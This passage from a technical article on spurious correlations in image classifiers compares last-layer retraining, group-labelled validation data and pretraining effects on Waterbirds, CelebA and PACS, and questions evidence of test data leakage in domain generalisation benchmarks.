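| Use of the group-labelled validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 74.9 | 46.9 |
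| Choosing the settings of ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Retraining the last block of layers | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network, without the training set | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Training a whole network from scratch, without the training set | 35.6 | 77.8 |

Retraining the last layer is the best use of the labels on both datasets. It gains 7 to 9 points over well-tuned ERM. The 41-point gain on CelebA overstates what retraining adds, because ERM gains about 33 points when the same kind of labels are used only to tune it. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their networks differently.

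The Waterbirds validation set also has an unusually large number of minority-group examples. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

### Why it works, and where it stops

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as skewed as the training data. If so, group labels would be unnecessary. Hill and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in each stage from 0.05 to 1. For a fair comparison, they also gave the ERM baseline the held-out data.

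Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the accuracy of a retrained model correlated strongly with that of an ERM model trained at the same ratio (above 0.9 on average). The correlation was weaker on CelebA and MultiNLI.

Hill and colleagues also explain the earlier result. On Waterbirds, the held-out data had come from the more balanced validation set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline had balanced classes in a way that lowers worst-group accuracy, which left more room for improvement.

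Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−*γp*), where *p* is the probability that the ERM model assigns to the correct label. A second factor balances the classes. With *γ* = 4, an example with *p* = 5% counts 37 times as much as one with *p* = 95%. A model that relies on backgrounds assigns a low *p* to many waterbirds on land, so these gain weight. Mislabelled images would also gain weight, which could be a problem on datasets with known label errors, such as Waterbirds.

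Retraining the last layer cannot supply features that the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit on images whose top half shows a 0 or a 1 as the shortcut and whose bottom half shows something harder to recognise. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy. When the digit always matched the label and the bottom half showed a car or a truck, the new layer did much worse.

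They also trained a network on the digits alone, so it could not have learned anything specific to cars or clothes. A new last layer trained on its features still distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy and cars from trucks with 61.4%. Both accuracies are about the same as those obtained with features from networks trained with a perfect shortcut. So under a perfect correlation, good accuracy after retraining does not prove that the first stage learned the core feature.

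Another limit appears in networks trained on ImageNet, which tend to classify by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer, fitted to images without their original textures, raised this to 34.0%. Training all the layers on these images raised it to 81.4%, which means that much of the preference for texture must lie in the earlier layers.

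### Who has the labels?

The benchmarks come with group labels, but a hospital or company usually has to make its own. Getting a few hundred balanced examples can also mean labelling many more. In the CelebA validation set, 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men. Even with hair colour already labelled, someone has to check the gender of about 3,000 people to find them, and has to suspect beforehand that gender is the shortcut.

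Methods meant to work without group labels often need them for tuning. Just Train Twice, for example, finds likely minority examples in the training set without group labels, but uses group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this literature depend on such labels for tuning, and argue that anyone who has them should also train on them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from 2026, still sorts competing methods by whether they use group labels from training data, validation data or both.

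Ordinary labels from the target are an alternative. They require access to the target, but nobody has to identify the shortcut. On Coloured MNIST, unlimited unlabelled images cannot show whether colour or shape has reversed. A single labelled image on which the two conflict will usually favour the right answer by 27 to 1. With ten labelled target images, the chance that shape gets more of them right than colour is over 99.9%. About a hundred are enough to establish, with over 99% probability, that reversed colour is better still. (These are calculations for two known features, and a network with thousands of features needs more data.)

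Target labels and group-balanced labels lead to different models. A model fitted to balanced data ignores colour, so it works equally well whichever way colour correlates with the label. If the target reverses the source correlation, a model fitted to it would fail badly if the correlation changed back. Target labels are also less useful if the target is as skewed as the source, as Hill and colleagues' experiments show for held-out data, because the rare cases then have little influence on the fit.

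### What pretraining contributes

For their main Waterbirds and CelebA results, Kirichenko and colleagues used networks pretrained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which include many birds. A further experiment shows how much this pretraining matters (worst-group accuracy in percent, with no ERM result for the last row).

| First stage | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: new last layer | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: new last layer |
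|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then ERM on the dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| ERM on the dataset from random weights | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| Pretraining only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, most of the ability to recognise birds comes from pretraining, because the training set's 4,795 images are too few for a network to learn good features from scratch. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and pretraining makes little difference there once the last layer is retrained.

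Fine-tuning with ERM damages a pretrained network's robustness mainly in the last layer, which learns to give the shortcut too much weight. It does not destroy the robustness of the features. In the table, fine-tuning improved the result after retraining by 4 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA.

Hill and colleagues found the same dependence on group balance with a small transformer, so the pattern is not specific to one architecture. Neither team tested models trained on images and captions from the web, whose features might respond differently to fine-tuning. More pretraining on labelled photographs did not remove the preference for texture. When shape and texture conflicted, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, followed shape 36% of the time, and a new last layer raised this only to 39.9%.

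### Do pretrained weights distort the comparison of methods?

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual ImageNet pretraining gives domain generalisation methods information about the target that they are not supposed to have, because the network has already learned from similar photographs and their category labels. They call this test data leakage, though they do not mean that the test images themselves are in ImageNet.

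Their main evidence compares two ways of using a pretrained network. One trains only the last layer on the source domains, and the other fine-tunes all layers. If the source data taught the network most of what it needs, fine-tuning should do better. These are the accuracies on PACS, each time with the other three domains as sources:

| Target domain | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
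| Photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Art paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Fine-tuning adds nothing on photographs, but its benefit grows as the target becomes less like ImageNet. On Office-Home, training only the last layer did better on average than fine-tuning (67.9% against 65.5%). With self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their category labels, fine-tuning did better (57.3% against 43.4% for the last layer alone).

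This is good evidence that pretraining supplies much of the accuracy on photographs. It is weaker evidence of leakage, because theoretical work cited by Yu and colleagues has shown that fine-tuning can also damage good general features.

Yu and colleagues compared ten methods again, this time with self-supervised pretraining. The table shows each method's average accuracy over five datasets, with its rank out of ten in brackets. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised pretraining methods, and the results in the last column also come from a transformer. SWAD averages a network's weights over many training steps, and Fishr trains the network for a form of invariance across domains.

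| Method | Supervised pretraining | MoCo-v2 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |

Some ranks change a lot, but ERM stays in the middle. In the last column, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh, so a change of several ranks there means little. The new comparisons differ from the old one in more than pretraining. Yu and colleagues tried fewer settings, held out two domains at a time on the two largest datasets, and reran SWAD and Fishr, whose older results came from the papers that proposed them. Leakage is therefore only one possible reason for Fishr's drop in rank.

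They also checked which kind of pretraining best predicts the ranking of methods trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised pretraining, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. This supports their recommendation of self-supervised pretraining only weakly, because with ten methods a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

SWAD beats ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points, the clearest gain in the comparison, and this gain does not depend on the kind of pretraining. But SWAD has no term that compares domains, so it improves ordinary training rather than looking for features that are stable across domains.

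When Yu and colleagues used target labels only to choose settings, average accuracy on DomainNet and NICO++ (photographs in different surroundings, such as grass or water) improved by just 0.1 to 1.3 points. In DomainBed, by contrast, choosing settings with target labels raised IRM's accuracy on the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST from 10% to 65%.

### Having seen the target, or ignoring the shortcut

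Models trained on web data make it even harder to know whether a target is new. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) for the claim that much of the apparent success of large pretrained models at domain generalisation comes from contaminated training data, but it does not give the size of the effect. Measuring it requires retraining the model without the pretraining images that resemble the target, then comparing the two models.

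The results on PACS show why contamination is a plausible explanation. A new last layer on frozen ImageNet features averaged 67.3% accuracy, whereas Zhu and colleagues reached 98.6% with frozen CLIP features. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, which presumably include many sketches and cartoons. This helps a user who wants to classify sketches, but it means the CLIP result may show very little about generalisation to unseen domains.

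Pretraining on data that resembles the target does not by itself stop a model from using a shortcut. A network pretrained on millions of coloured digits would still predict from colour after ERM on the usual Coloured MNIST source domains.

The two effects are easiest to separate on CelebA. Pretraining on ImageNet raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by only 7 points, from 39.8% to 46.9%, while fitting a new last layer to group-balanced data added another 41 points. A model can therefore score well on a new domain while still relying on a shortcut.
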